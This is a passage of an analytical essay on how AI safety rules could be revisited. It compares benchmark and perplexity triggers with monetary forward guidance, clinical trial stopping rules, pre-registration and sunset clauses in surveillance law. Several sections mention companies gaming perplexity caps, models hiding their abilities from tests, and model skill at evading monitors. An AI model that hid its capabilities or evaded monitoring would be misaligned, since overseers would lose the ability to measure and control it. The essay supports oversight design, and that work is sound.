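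Carney said the Bank's guidance had given businesses the confidence to hire and spend, and the Fed said that dropping the 6.5% threshold did not change its intentions. Neither bank raised rates before unemployment reached its threshold, so both kept the promise as written. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis gave the British policy only a grudging welcome, calling it a small mercy in his blog post *The MPC's Forward Guidance* (Mainly Macro, 2013). Narayana Kocherlakota, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against the American change, partly because he thought the new wording would make policy less certain. In June 2014, after several shifts in the Bank's signals about rates, the British MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend".

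Much of the trouble came from what traders and economists expected. Market interest rates rose after the August announcement, and one of the explanations the Bank of England (2013) listed in its September minutes was that traders might have expected a lower threshold or looser knockouts. In a Reuters survey mentioned in the November minutes (Bank of England, 2013), most economists expected the first rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7%. They treated the threshold as something close to a date for a rise, although the Bank had promised only a review.

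The trigger did little harm to the Bank's decisions, though. Unemployment fell to 6.9% in the three months to February 2014. An automatic rule would have raised rates that spring, when inflation was already below target and falling towards about zero in 2015. The Bank instead waited until November 2017 to raise rates.

### Tests that run out

Unemployment can keep rising or falling, but most AI tests have a maximum score. A test *saturates* when scores get so close to that maximum that they no longer distinguish one model from another.

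A trigger can even be set higher than a model can realistically score. MMLU, a test of general knowledge from 2020, was for years the standard way to compare language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best score was 43.9% when the test launched, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. If a company had promised in 2020 to reconsider its rules when a model reached 95%, it would not yet have had to do so.

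The FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark reached its limit in a different way. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 量子位. A trigger set at a score of 50% would have worked once, but the test can't show how far the next model has advanced beyond Astra.

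Choosing a replacement test then becomes a major revision of the rule. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3% of them and the other four models solved none. The same model can therefore score near the maximum on one mathematics test and near zero on another. A company that kept its 50% trigger when it switched tests would make its rule much looser or stricter without changing the number. It would do better to choose the new test early, for example when the best score on the old one passes 70%, while both tests still give useful results that it can compare.

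### Perplexity as a shared limit

A measure with no such ceiling in sight became the subject of a public argument in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If a passage has N tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token before seeing it, then:

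log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's models went from about 0.99 on this logarithmic scale for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. He suggested that companies agree not to pass a certain level until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, publicly called for such limits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

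The proposal sets a perplexity level at which companies must stop (an action threshold) and a milestone that allows them to raise the limit (a revision trigger). Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He gave no level for the first limit, and most of the debate has been about perplexity. The milestone looks harder to write. Companies can at least compute a perplexity, but they would have to agree on whether a new monitoring method really works when all of them would want it to work.

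Even the number is ambiguous, because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 120 for each. The model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 1.2, while the one that splits it into 150 scores 0.8 and looks far more advanced. People at OpenAI replied that this is easy to adjust for, which seems right, because dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

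Gaming is harder to fix. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but found three drawbacks in this one. One is that a company could easily make its score worse without making the model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives probability zero to any token with a Z in it, and the logarithm of zero makes its perplexity infinite.

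In a subtler version, a company leaves some kind of text, such as sports results, out of training, and this text makes up 2% of the shared test. If the model then gives the right token a twentieth of the probability it would otherwise have given, the loss on that text rises by about 3 in natural logarithms, and the average loss across the test rises by 0.06. That is between a quarter and a third of the improvement since GPT-3.5, even though the model's dangerous abilities are unchanged. An auditor who inspected the training data might notice. But Larsen and colleagues point out that companies also change their training methods for honest reasons, and it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

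This is a case of *Goodhart's law*. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. Unemployment was fairly safe from this, since no British firm would have hired people just to change the national rate. AI measurements are much more vulnerable because they come from a handful of companies, each measuring its own models. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, and Larsen and colleagues prefer it to a standard a company can meet by writing a persuasive argument that its model is safe.

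Kaplan's other objections would hold even if everyone were honest. Perplexity measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from a later stage, *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for solving problems. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects a limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions.

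Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress perplexity misses. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is not sure of, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues worry that further training could already turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

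### Is it enough to open a review?

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the standard over time. A more general reply is that a trigger doesn't need to be very good if it only brings people together to look at the evidence, because they can disregard a misleading number. The Bank of England's experience supports this more than the other failures do.

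| What goes wrong | Example | If the trigger changes the rule by itself | If it only opens a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The indicator moves for an unexpected reason | UK unemployment in 2013–14 | The rule changes at the wrong time | Reviewers can keep the rule |
| The measurement is ambiguous | Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | People dispute what the rule now is | People dispute whether to meet |
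| Someone games the indicator to keep it below the level | A model that predicts sports results badly | The rule never changes | The review never opens |
| The test saturates below the level | A 95% trigger on MMLU | The rule never changes | The review never opens |
| The indicator misses what matters | o3 overtaking GPT-4.5 | The rule never changes | The review never opens |

Opening a review helps when a trigger fires wrongly, but not when it fails to fire, as in the last three rows. These missed triggers are probably the more dangerous cases for AI, since a company that wants to avoid a stricter rule has a strong incentive to keep its indicator below the trigger level. Staff may also push an indicator up to loosen a rule, and a review offers some protection against that.

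Letting any one of several indicators trigger a review makes it less likely that a real problem will be missed. Kaplan suggests tracking a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, alongside pretraining loss. If each of these four indicators had a 60% chance of catching a real problem, and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 97% of the time. They would not be fully independent, because a model that hides its abilities from one test may hide them from the others. More indicators also mean more false alarms. With monthly readings and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, four indicators would lead to two or three needless reviews a year, and a committee that repeatedly meets for no reason soon stops preparing.

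A review also hands the decision back to people who may want a particular answer, and it often does so at a bad time. Companies tend to run their most thorough tests on a model shortly before release, so a trigger that depends on those tests will often fire in launch week. Testing earlier in training would help.

A trigger's consequence can also depend on whether it is meant to loosen or tighten a rule. A trigger for loosening can safely just open a review, because the stricter rule stays in force while people argue. If a trigger for tightening only opens a review, the weaker rule stays in force, so delay favours whoever wants to keep it. A company could instead let that trigger tighten the rule at once for thirty days and hold the review during that time. For example, if reviewers started approving the agent's requests faster than they could read them, a second person would have to approve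 each one until the committee had met. A false alarm would then slow the company's work for a month.

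## What has deciding in advance achieved in clinical trials and research?

A company that keeps reconsidering a safety rule gets many chances to loosen it by mistake. Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial's results while it is still running. Statisticians worked out in the 1960s how serious the problem is, and researchers have since tried several ways of committing themselves in advance.

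### Why repeated looks mislead

In a simple trial, researchers give some patients a new drug and others a *placebo*, a treatment with no active ingredient, and compare the two groups. Even if the drug does nothing, one group will usually do slightly better by luck. Researchers therefore calculate a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the drug had no effect. By convention, they call a result *significant* if p is below 5%, so about one in twenty trials of a useless drug gives a false positive.

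A 5% significance threshold keeps the chance of a false positive at 5% only if researchers test the data once. If they test five times as results come in, and stop as soon as p falls below 5%, the chance rises to about 14%, as Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969. With ten tests it is about 19%. Five tests would give a higher figure, 1 − 0.95⁵ or about 23%, if each used only new patients. But each test includes the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

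Researchers continue the trial and look again when a result isn't significant, but stop when it is. If a significant result arose by chance, they never collect the further data that could have weakened it.

The same thing can happen to a safety rule. Suppose engineers propose every quarter to drop the rule that a human must approve an AI agent's changes, and each time the safety committee has a 5% chance of agreeing when it shouldn't. If the committee judges new evidence each quarter, the chance of at least one wrong decision in five years is 64%, and one is enough to remove the rule. Once people stop checking the agent's changes, the company also loses the evidence that would have revealed the mistake.

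The parallel is weak in some places. A drug's chemistry stays the same throughout a trial, but the company's agent may run on a new model by next quarter, so a committee that refuses in March and agrees in September may be responding to a real improvement. Statisticians can calculate a trial's error rate because researchers assign patients to groups at random, but nobody knows how often a safety committee is wrong. The company can also restore its rule within a week if it notices the mistake in time, while researchers who have announced that a drug saves lives can hardly go back to giving patients a placebo. The calculation therefore justifies demanding stronger evidence when a proposal keeps coming back, but not forbidding people from asking again.

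### Stopping boundaries

A trial can allow repeated looks at its data if it sets a stricter standard for each one. In 1974, Klim McPherson showed that researchers who plan ten looks can keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5% by requiring p to be below 1.07% at each look. Gluud and Thorlund credit his short note with explaining the problem with repeated looks to doctors who could not follow the earlier mathematics (*Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, 2025).

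Statisticians later came to favour *stopping boundaries* that are very hard to cross early on, when a handful of deaths can swing the result. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts out extremely strict and relaxes as data accumulate. The Haybittle-Peto boundary sets one strict level for every early look and leaves the final test almost unchanged. For a trial with five looks, p must be below these levels:

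| Look | Same standard each time | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.84% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 (final) | 1.6% | 4.1% | 5% |

Under Haybittle-Peto, the four early looks can add at most 0.4 percentage points to the 5% risk of a false positive, so the number of looks hardly matters. For this reason, *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, which used a similar boundary, did not fix a schedule of looks. The same pattern would suit a safety rule with a yearly review. The committee could loosen the rule on ordinary evidence at the review, but only on overwhelming evidence between reviews.

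### Data monitoring committees

In many large trials, a *data monitoring committee* reviews the results during the trial. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft of an international guideline, recommends that anyone who sees results by treatment group have no conflict of interest and be external to the *sponsor*, the company or body responsible for the trial. Doctors and patients should not see these results either. Doctors who heard that a drug looked weak might enrol fewer patients, or different ones, which would make the final result hard to interpret. At an AI company, by contrast, the people who want to release a model can often follow its safety results as they come in.

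These committees usually advise rather than decide. In a trial of blood sugar control in intensive care, the organisers could reject their monitoring board's advice to stop, but they committed in *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges* to telling the ethics committee if they did.

If the results cross a boundary for benefit, the committee may recommend stopping the trial but doesn't have to. Continuing does not make a false positive more likely, but stopping before the results reach the boundary does. The draft guideline also asks researchers to list in advance the factors that might lead them to depart from a rule, and to state in the plan if their statistics are valid only when they follow the rule strictly.

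### A committee that carried on

The three CHARM trials, sponsored by AstraZeneca, compared the drug candesartan with a placebo in 7,599 people with chronic heart failure. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Candesartan in Heart Failure* (Pocock, Wang and colleagues, 2005) describes the work of the monitoring committee, two physicians and a statistician who met every six months. They had agreed with the organisers and the sponsor on a stopping rule for deaths from any cause, called a Haybittle-Peto boundary. To stop for benefit, p had to be below 0.1%, or below 0.01% during the first eighteen months. The committee could stop for harm on weaker evidence. After eighteen months, p below 1% was enough if more patients were dying on candesartan.

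| Review | Deaths on candesartan | Deaths on placebo | p-value | Level for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | 76 | 123 | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| July 2000 | 133 | 198 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| March 2001 | 260 | 339 | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| August 2001 | 387 | 474 | 0.103% | 0.1% |
| February 2002 | 556 | 631 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| August 2002 | 682 | 756 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Final result | 886 | 945 | 5.5% | – |

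In March 2001 the results crossed the boundary, and the committee voted unanimously to continue. Only one of the three trials on its own showed a significant difference in deaths. Specialists had yet to confirm many of the reported hospital admissions and other events. Patients would take the drug for years, but most had been enrolled for a much shorter time. No earlier trial had shown that drugs of this type prolong life in heart failure, and results from a small one had suggested the opposite. The committee also knew that trials stopped when results are at a high point tend to overestimate a drug's benefit.

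The apparent reduction in the risk of death shrank from 24% at that meeting to 9% at the end, which was just short of statistical significance. The extra two years also gave a clear result on the three trials' main outcome. Candesartan reduced the combined risk of cardiovascular death and hospital admission for heart failure by 16%.

Pocock and colleagues conclude that stopping at the boundary would have been misleading. Three of them had sat on the committee, so they were judging their own decision, and in 2001 they could not have known how it would turn out. If the drug had been preventing a quarter of deaths, the delay would have led to avoidable deaths among patients on the placebo. After that meeting, another 606 patients on the placebo and 626 on candesartan died.

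The early result may have been a real benefit of candesartan that then stopped growing, rather than luck, since nearly all the difference in cardiovascular deaths arose during patients' first year of treatment. Either way, the boundary applied only to the difference in deaths so far, while the committee had to judge whether doctors should prescribe the drug for years.

Early results in a British leukaemia trial were misleading. At two reviews in 1998, an extra course of treatment seemed to cut the death rate by about half, with p-values of 0.3% and 0.2%. According to *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects*, later results from 1,078 patients showed no benefit.

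The CHARM committee followed its own rules when it continued the trial. Its charter allowed stopping only if the results crossed the boundary and also amounted to proof beyond reasonable doubt that would probably change how doctors treat patients. A trigger for loosening a safety rule works in much the same way if it only opens a review, because the safety committee must still weigh everything the trigger doesn't measure.

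A committee can also respond to signs of harm without stopping a trial. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* describes a trial of hormone therapy in which the number of blood clots crossed a boundary for harm. The committee let the trial continue but advised the organisers to warn every participant, change the protocol to reduce the risk and publish the data on clots.

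### What pre-registration changed

Researchers can also raise the chance of a false positive by measuring many outcomes and reporting whichever came out best. If a drug has no effect on twenty unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will look significant is again 64%. To prevent this, researchers *pre-register* a study. Before they see the data, they publish a dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, opened in 2000, and in 2005 leading medical journals made registration in advance a condition of publication.

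*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that registering trials in advance mattered. Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered in advance, and only 2 of them found such a benefit.

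Registration is a plausible cause of the drop in the success rate, because 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have been similar to what it was before 2000.

Because the trials split so cleanly around 2000, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from other changes at that time. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so new treatments had less to add, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain the trend. The institute also became more involved in designing and running the trials. The two doubt that a shortage of good new drugs was the cause, because US regulators had already approved all the treatments. Researchers also didn't switch to tougher comparisons, since they used a placebo in about 60% of the trials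 in both periods.

A change in what trials measured does not seem to explain the fall. Earlier trials also more often measured things like blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival, but among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a stroke or heart attack, successes still dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. But the later success rate is low even compared with other big trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 very large trials across medicine found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but nobody knows how much, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim it was the cause.

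Some journals go further with *registered reports*. Reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal promises to publish an accepted study whatever the result, so researchers no longer need a positive one. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The gap is very large, though part of it may come from what researchers choose to submit, since registered reports more often repeat earlier studies that people have reason to doubt. An AI company could copy the format by having reviewers approve a safety test and its pass mark before anyone trains the model.

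### How often researchers depart from their plans

Many researchers register a plan and then depart from it. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles that had checked a total of 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. Between 29% and 37% of studies had changed at least one main outcome, for example by dropping it or measuring it at a different time. Among studies that changed any outcome, only 4% to 19% disclosed a change.

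Newer research has found similar or worse results. Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, compared the first and latest registry entries of 54 trials. In 26 of them, researchers had made a major change to a main outcome, such as adding or removing one. When smaller changes are included, such as a new secondary outcome, the number of trials with changes rises to 51. In about 90% of those, researchers did not acknowledge any changes in either the registry or the published paper. In 50 of the 51, they recorded the changes after they had finished collecting data on the main outcome, and in 19 they did so after publication.

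Other recent samples are small, and their results vary a lot. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) found that only 4 of 13 trials of exercise after knee replacement reported their registered main outcome unchanged. In *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026), the published main outcome differed from the registered one in only 8 of 45 trials. But that comparison used the last registry entry before publication, so it would miss any change researchers had already made to the entry. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* (2026) found that 31 of 42 studies of health policies and programmes departed from their protocols on at least one outcome. It found a justification for only 28% of the altered outcomes.

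Psychologists have done no better. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a journal's badge for pre-registration. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every departure, and the other 24 each left at least one departure undisclosed.

These figures overstate the amount of misconduct, because many departures are trivial or sensible. One team in the psychology sample planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and reported it. In the sleep trials, the most common change was to describe an outcome more precisely. The 2023 review found that only 49% to 66% of changes favoured a significant result, which is not far from what neutral changes would produce. But readers can't tell which changes are innocent unless the researchers disclose them. Anyone who reads about CHARM knows that the results crossed the boundary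 and can judge the committee's reasons for carrying on, whereas most readers of the sleep trials would not know that anything had changed.

### A plan needs someone to check it

Registries already let anyone spot most of these departures, but few people check. In one trial, medical journals sent their reviewers information about each study's registration, and the 2023 review reports that this made no detectable difference. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a more direct approach, in which journals assigned a reviewer specifically to compare each manuscript with its registration. The researchers who submitted the 21 manuscripts addressed most of the comments. This was only a feasibility test with no comparison group, but it suggests that someone has to be assigned to do the checking.

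Both the 2023 review and Forbes and colleagues found fewer changes in trials with industry funding, although drug companies stand to gain a lot from a favourable result. One likely reason is that regulators compare a company's results with its plan before they approve a drug, though neither study tested this.

An AI company's safety framework is also a public plan, but outsiders can check the company's actions against it only if the company publishes enough detail. Before each release, the company could have someone other than the model's developers compare the tests and protections with those the rule required when training began. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a plan for a study of attitudes to AI in surgery, offers a useful format for reporting the result. Its researchers will list each departure from the plan with the original decision, the change, the reason and what the analysis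 would have shown under the original plan. For a safety rule, that last entry would show whether the model would have passed under the old version.

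## What do expiry dates and scheduled reviews add?

Unlike a clinical trial, a safety rule has no natural end at which someone has to decide what the results mean, so people can go for years without deciding whether the rule still fits. An expiry or review date forces them to decide, but the outcome may depend on whether it takes a winning vote to keep the rule or to change it.

### Who has to gather support again

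A sunset clause ends a rule unless its supporters win approval to renew it, whereas a scheduled review leaves the rule in place unless its opponents win approval to change it. Where agreement is hard to reach, the side that needs approval usually fails to get it.

Suppose a decision needs the consent of three bodies, and each independently has a 70% chance of favouring a rule and a 30% chance of opposing it. Under a sunset clause, the rule survives only if all three favour renewing it, which happens 34% of the time. Under a scheduled review, the rule stays unless all three agree to repeal it, so it survives 97% of the time, even though the bodies' views are the same in both cases. In real legislatures, the bodies' views are less independent because members of one party tend to vote together, so the gap is usually narrower.

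Congress considered both repealing and renewing the US ban on assault weapons. In September 1994, it banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, for ten years. In March 1996 the House of Representatives voted 239 to 173 to repeal the ban, but the Senate never took up the bill. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the ban to another bill, but then rejected that bill. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban lapsed on 13 September 2004, although President Bush had said he would sign a renewal. Each time, one chamber voted to change the default outcome, which was for the ban to continue in 1996 and to lapse in 2004, but the change needed the approval of both chambers.

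The expiry date did give people a reason to look at the evidence. The criminologist Christopher Koper evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004 and concluded that renewing it would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best, perhaps too small to measure. One reason was that the law exempted guns and magazines people already owned, including millions of large magazines. Ten years may have been too short to test the rule. But nothing about how the ban ended suggests that it ended because of this evidence, and supporters have been unable to restore it. The House passed a new ban by 217 to 213 in 2022, but the Senate did not vote on it.

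A sunset clause can still be worth accepting if the alternative is no rule. The House first approved the ban by only two votes, and it might have failed if it had been permanent. An AI company's board might likewise agree to try an expensive protection for a year, even if it would refuse to adopt it permanently.

### What happens by neglect

People forget, run out of time and fail to agree, so an expiry date is dangerous on a protection and useful on a permission.

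| What has the date | Sunset clause, and nobody acts | Scheduled review, and nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A protection, such as human approval of an AI agent's changes | The protection ends | The protection continues |
| A permission, such as a waiver or a trial without approval | The protection returns | The permission continues |

A company could therefore put a scheduled review on the approval rule and an expiry date on every waiver from it. If a waiver for an emergency repair expires after 24 hours, a tired manager can forget about it without leaving the rule suspended. Anyone who wants a waiver every weekend has to ask each time, which at least makes the habit visible.

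Some rules contain both a permission and a protection. For example, a rule might let an agent make minor changes alone, provided that someone checks a tenth of them afterwards. It is usually safest to write down what will apply if the whole rule lapses, such as "human approval of all changes", instead of leaving a gap.

### Temporary powers in American surveillance law

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, so that Congress would have to examine them in calmer conditions. Congress extended the deadline twice by a few weeks. In March 2006 it added some safeguards, including audits by the Justice Department's inspector general, but made fourteen of the sixteen powers permanent.

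One of the two powers that kept an expiry date let the government demand business records. Congress renewed it several times while intelligence agencies were secretly using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The public learned of this only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection when it next renewed the power in 2015. The expiry date had repeatedly brought the power back before Congress, but it led to a real change only after the public knew how the power was being used. The power lapsed in March 2020.

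Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a longer record of expiry dates and renewals. Since 2008 it has let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through US companies, without a separate court order for each target. Agencies also pick up Americans' messages with those targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), Congress has put a new expiry date in every renewal and has generally used the renewals to change the law.

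The first renewal, in 2012, only extended the power. The one in 2024 made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026). Some tightened the law. After the FBI repeatedly broke the rules on searching the collected data for Americans' communications, Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures for those searches into law. Other changes loosened the law by letting agencies collect information on drug trafficking and demand help from more kinds of company. A renewal deadline gives anyone with a proposal a chance to change the law, including people who want fewer limits.

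*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The approaching deadline may have contributed, because the FBI had good reason to improve its record before asking Congress to renew Section 702. But the FBI had begun changing its own procedures before the 2024 law, and supporters and critics of Section 702 disagree about what the figures mean.

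### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 renewal lasted two years, and in 2026 Congress failed to agree on another. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes months of short extensions. The House passed a three-year renewal in April, but it stalled in the Senate in early June. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, and the law expired the next day.

Part of the dispute was about the law itself, because a group of Republicans wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' communications. Other objections had little to do with the law. Democrats were protesting against President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as temporary intelligence chief, and after the lapse Trump refused to approve a renewal unless Congress also passed an election bill. A deadline gives bargaining power to anyone who can block a renewal, and they may use it to get something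 unrelated.

The lapse did not stop the surveillance. A special court approves the programme's procedures for a year at a time, and reportedly last did so in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law's transition provisions keep existing orders in force until they expire. Agencies can therefore probably continue until March 2027. Companies could challenge this in court, although judges upheld similar orders in 2008 after an earlier law expired.

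Before the deadline, members of both parties had warned of grave danger if the law lapsed. By July, Roll Call found little urgency to restore it, partly because collection was continuing. The grace period prevented a sudden loss of intelligence but also removed most of the pressure to decide. By November, supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress took office. Baratta (2026) noted in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Supporters had not settled the matter by 18 November.

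Whether the lapse made anyone safer depends on which harm matters more. McKinney (2026), in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, welcomed it on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because the default now favours privacy. Intelligence officials see the same default as a threat to lives. The lapse also ended some protections, because Sections 703 and 704, which required individual court orders for targeting Americans abroad, expired on the same day as Section 702. Two Republican committee chairmen had already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. So an expired power may return in another form, possibly with fewer limits than the law had set.

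### Re-examination or routine renewal?

Legal scholars disagree about whether temporary laws bring better decisions. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, defended them, particularly for newly recognised risks. Lawmakers who must act before they know much can pass a first version, watch what happens and decide again with better information. Much of what Congress passes already works this way. Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, argued that some temporary uncertainty about the law is acceptable because it helps the law keep up with society, and so makes it more dependable in the long run.

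Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, doubted that temporary laws give lawmakers more information or flexibility, and argued that such laws harm the political process. The surveillance cases support both sides. Consistent with Gersen's view, Congress learned about the FBI's improper searches and responded when Section 702 next came up for renewal. But it repeatedly renewed the power to demand business records without a public debate about that power's main use, and in 2026 unrelated disputes determined the timing.

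Renewal can also become a formality under pressure. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) found that sunset clauses were in high demand in Covid-19 laws, mainly to ensure that restrictions lasted no longer than necessary. Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 expired after two years and required a vote in the House of Commons every six months. At the first vote, in September 2020, MPs had ninety minutes of debate and could only keep or end the temporary powers as a whole, so an MP who objected to one power could not vote against it alone. MPs kept the powers by 330 votes to 24.

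Texas has put far more work into its expiry dates. Since 1977, most of its state agencies have been due for abolition about every twelve years unless the legislature passes a law to continue them. Before each deadline, a Sunset Advisory Commission of ten legislators and two members of the public examines the agency. The commission's staff spend months on a report, the public can comment, and the commission recommends changes. The legislature has abolished roughly forty agencies entirely, and about fifty more while moving their work elsewhere. Most agencies survive, but usually with changes to how they work, so the number of abolitions understates what the reviews achieve.

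Even this system can put a useful protection at risk. In 2017, the Texas legislature ended its regular session without continuing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, because its leaders were fighting over property taxes and which bathrooms transgender people could use. Nobody was seriously proposing to stop licensing doctors. The governor had to call a special session to prevent the board from being abolished. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that gives a legislature influence over agencies. Here, Texas politicians used it against one another.

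*An iridescent sunset* (Jones and Quandt, 2025) compared the economic effects of state sunset laws and associated the most consistent gains with laws that put expiry dates on agencies. Expiry dates on individual rules helped only when legislators examined the rules properly and a rule would actually lapse without a vote. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a think tank, and economic gains are weak evidence about safety. Still, the finding fits the other cases. People have little reason to prepare for a renewal that they know will pass.

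A sunset clause makes people pay attention to a protection only if the protection might actually expire, which is a problem for anyone using the clause to keep the protection up to date. A company can get some of the same attention more safely by attaching a consequence to a missed review. For example, if the safety committee has not reported by 31 January, the approval rule could stay in force while the company suspends all waivers from it. People who rely on the waivers would then make sure the review took place.

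### Scheduled reviews in European AI law

The EU's AI Act relies on scheduled reviews. Article 112 requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to change the Act's list of banned practices and its list of high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring. Both lists stay in force if nobody acts. Broader reviews are due by August 2028 and August 2029, and then every four years.

The first annual report, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission had consulted member states in May and June 2025. Most of those at the meeting on banned practices saw no need to change the list. They said it was too early to judge, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and nobody could yet enforce them. Many said the same about the high-risk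 uses, where the rules did not yet apply. One country suggested a ban on AI built to develop or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other laws covered this well enough, but flagged it for further monitoring.

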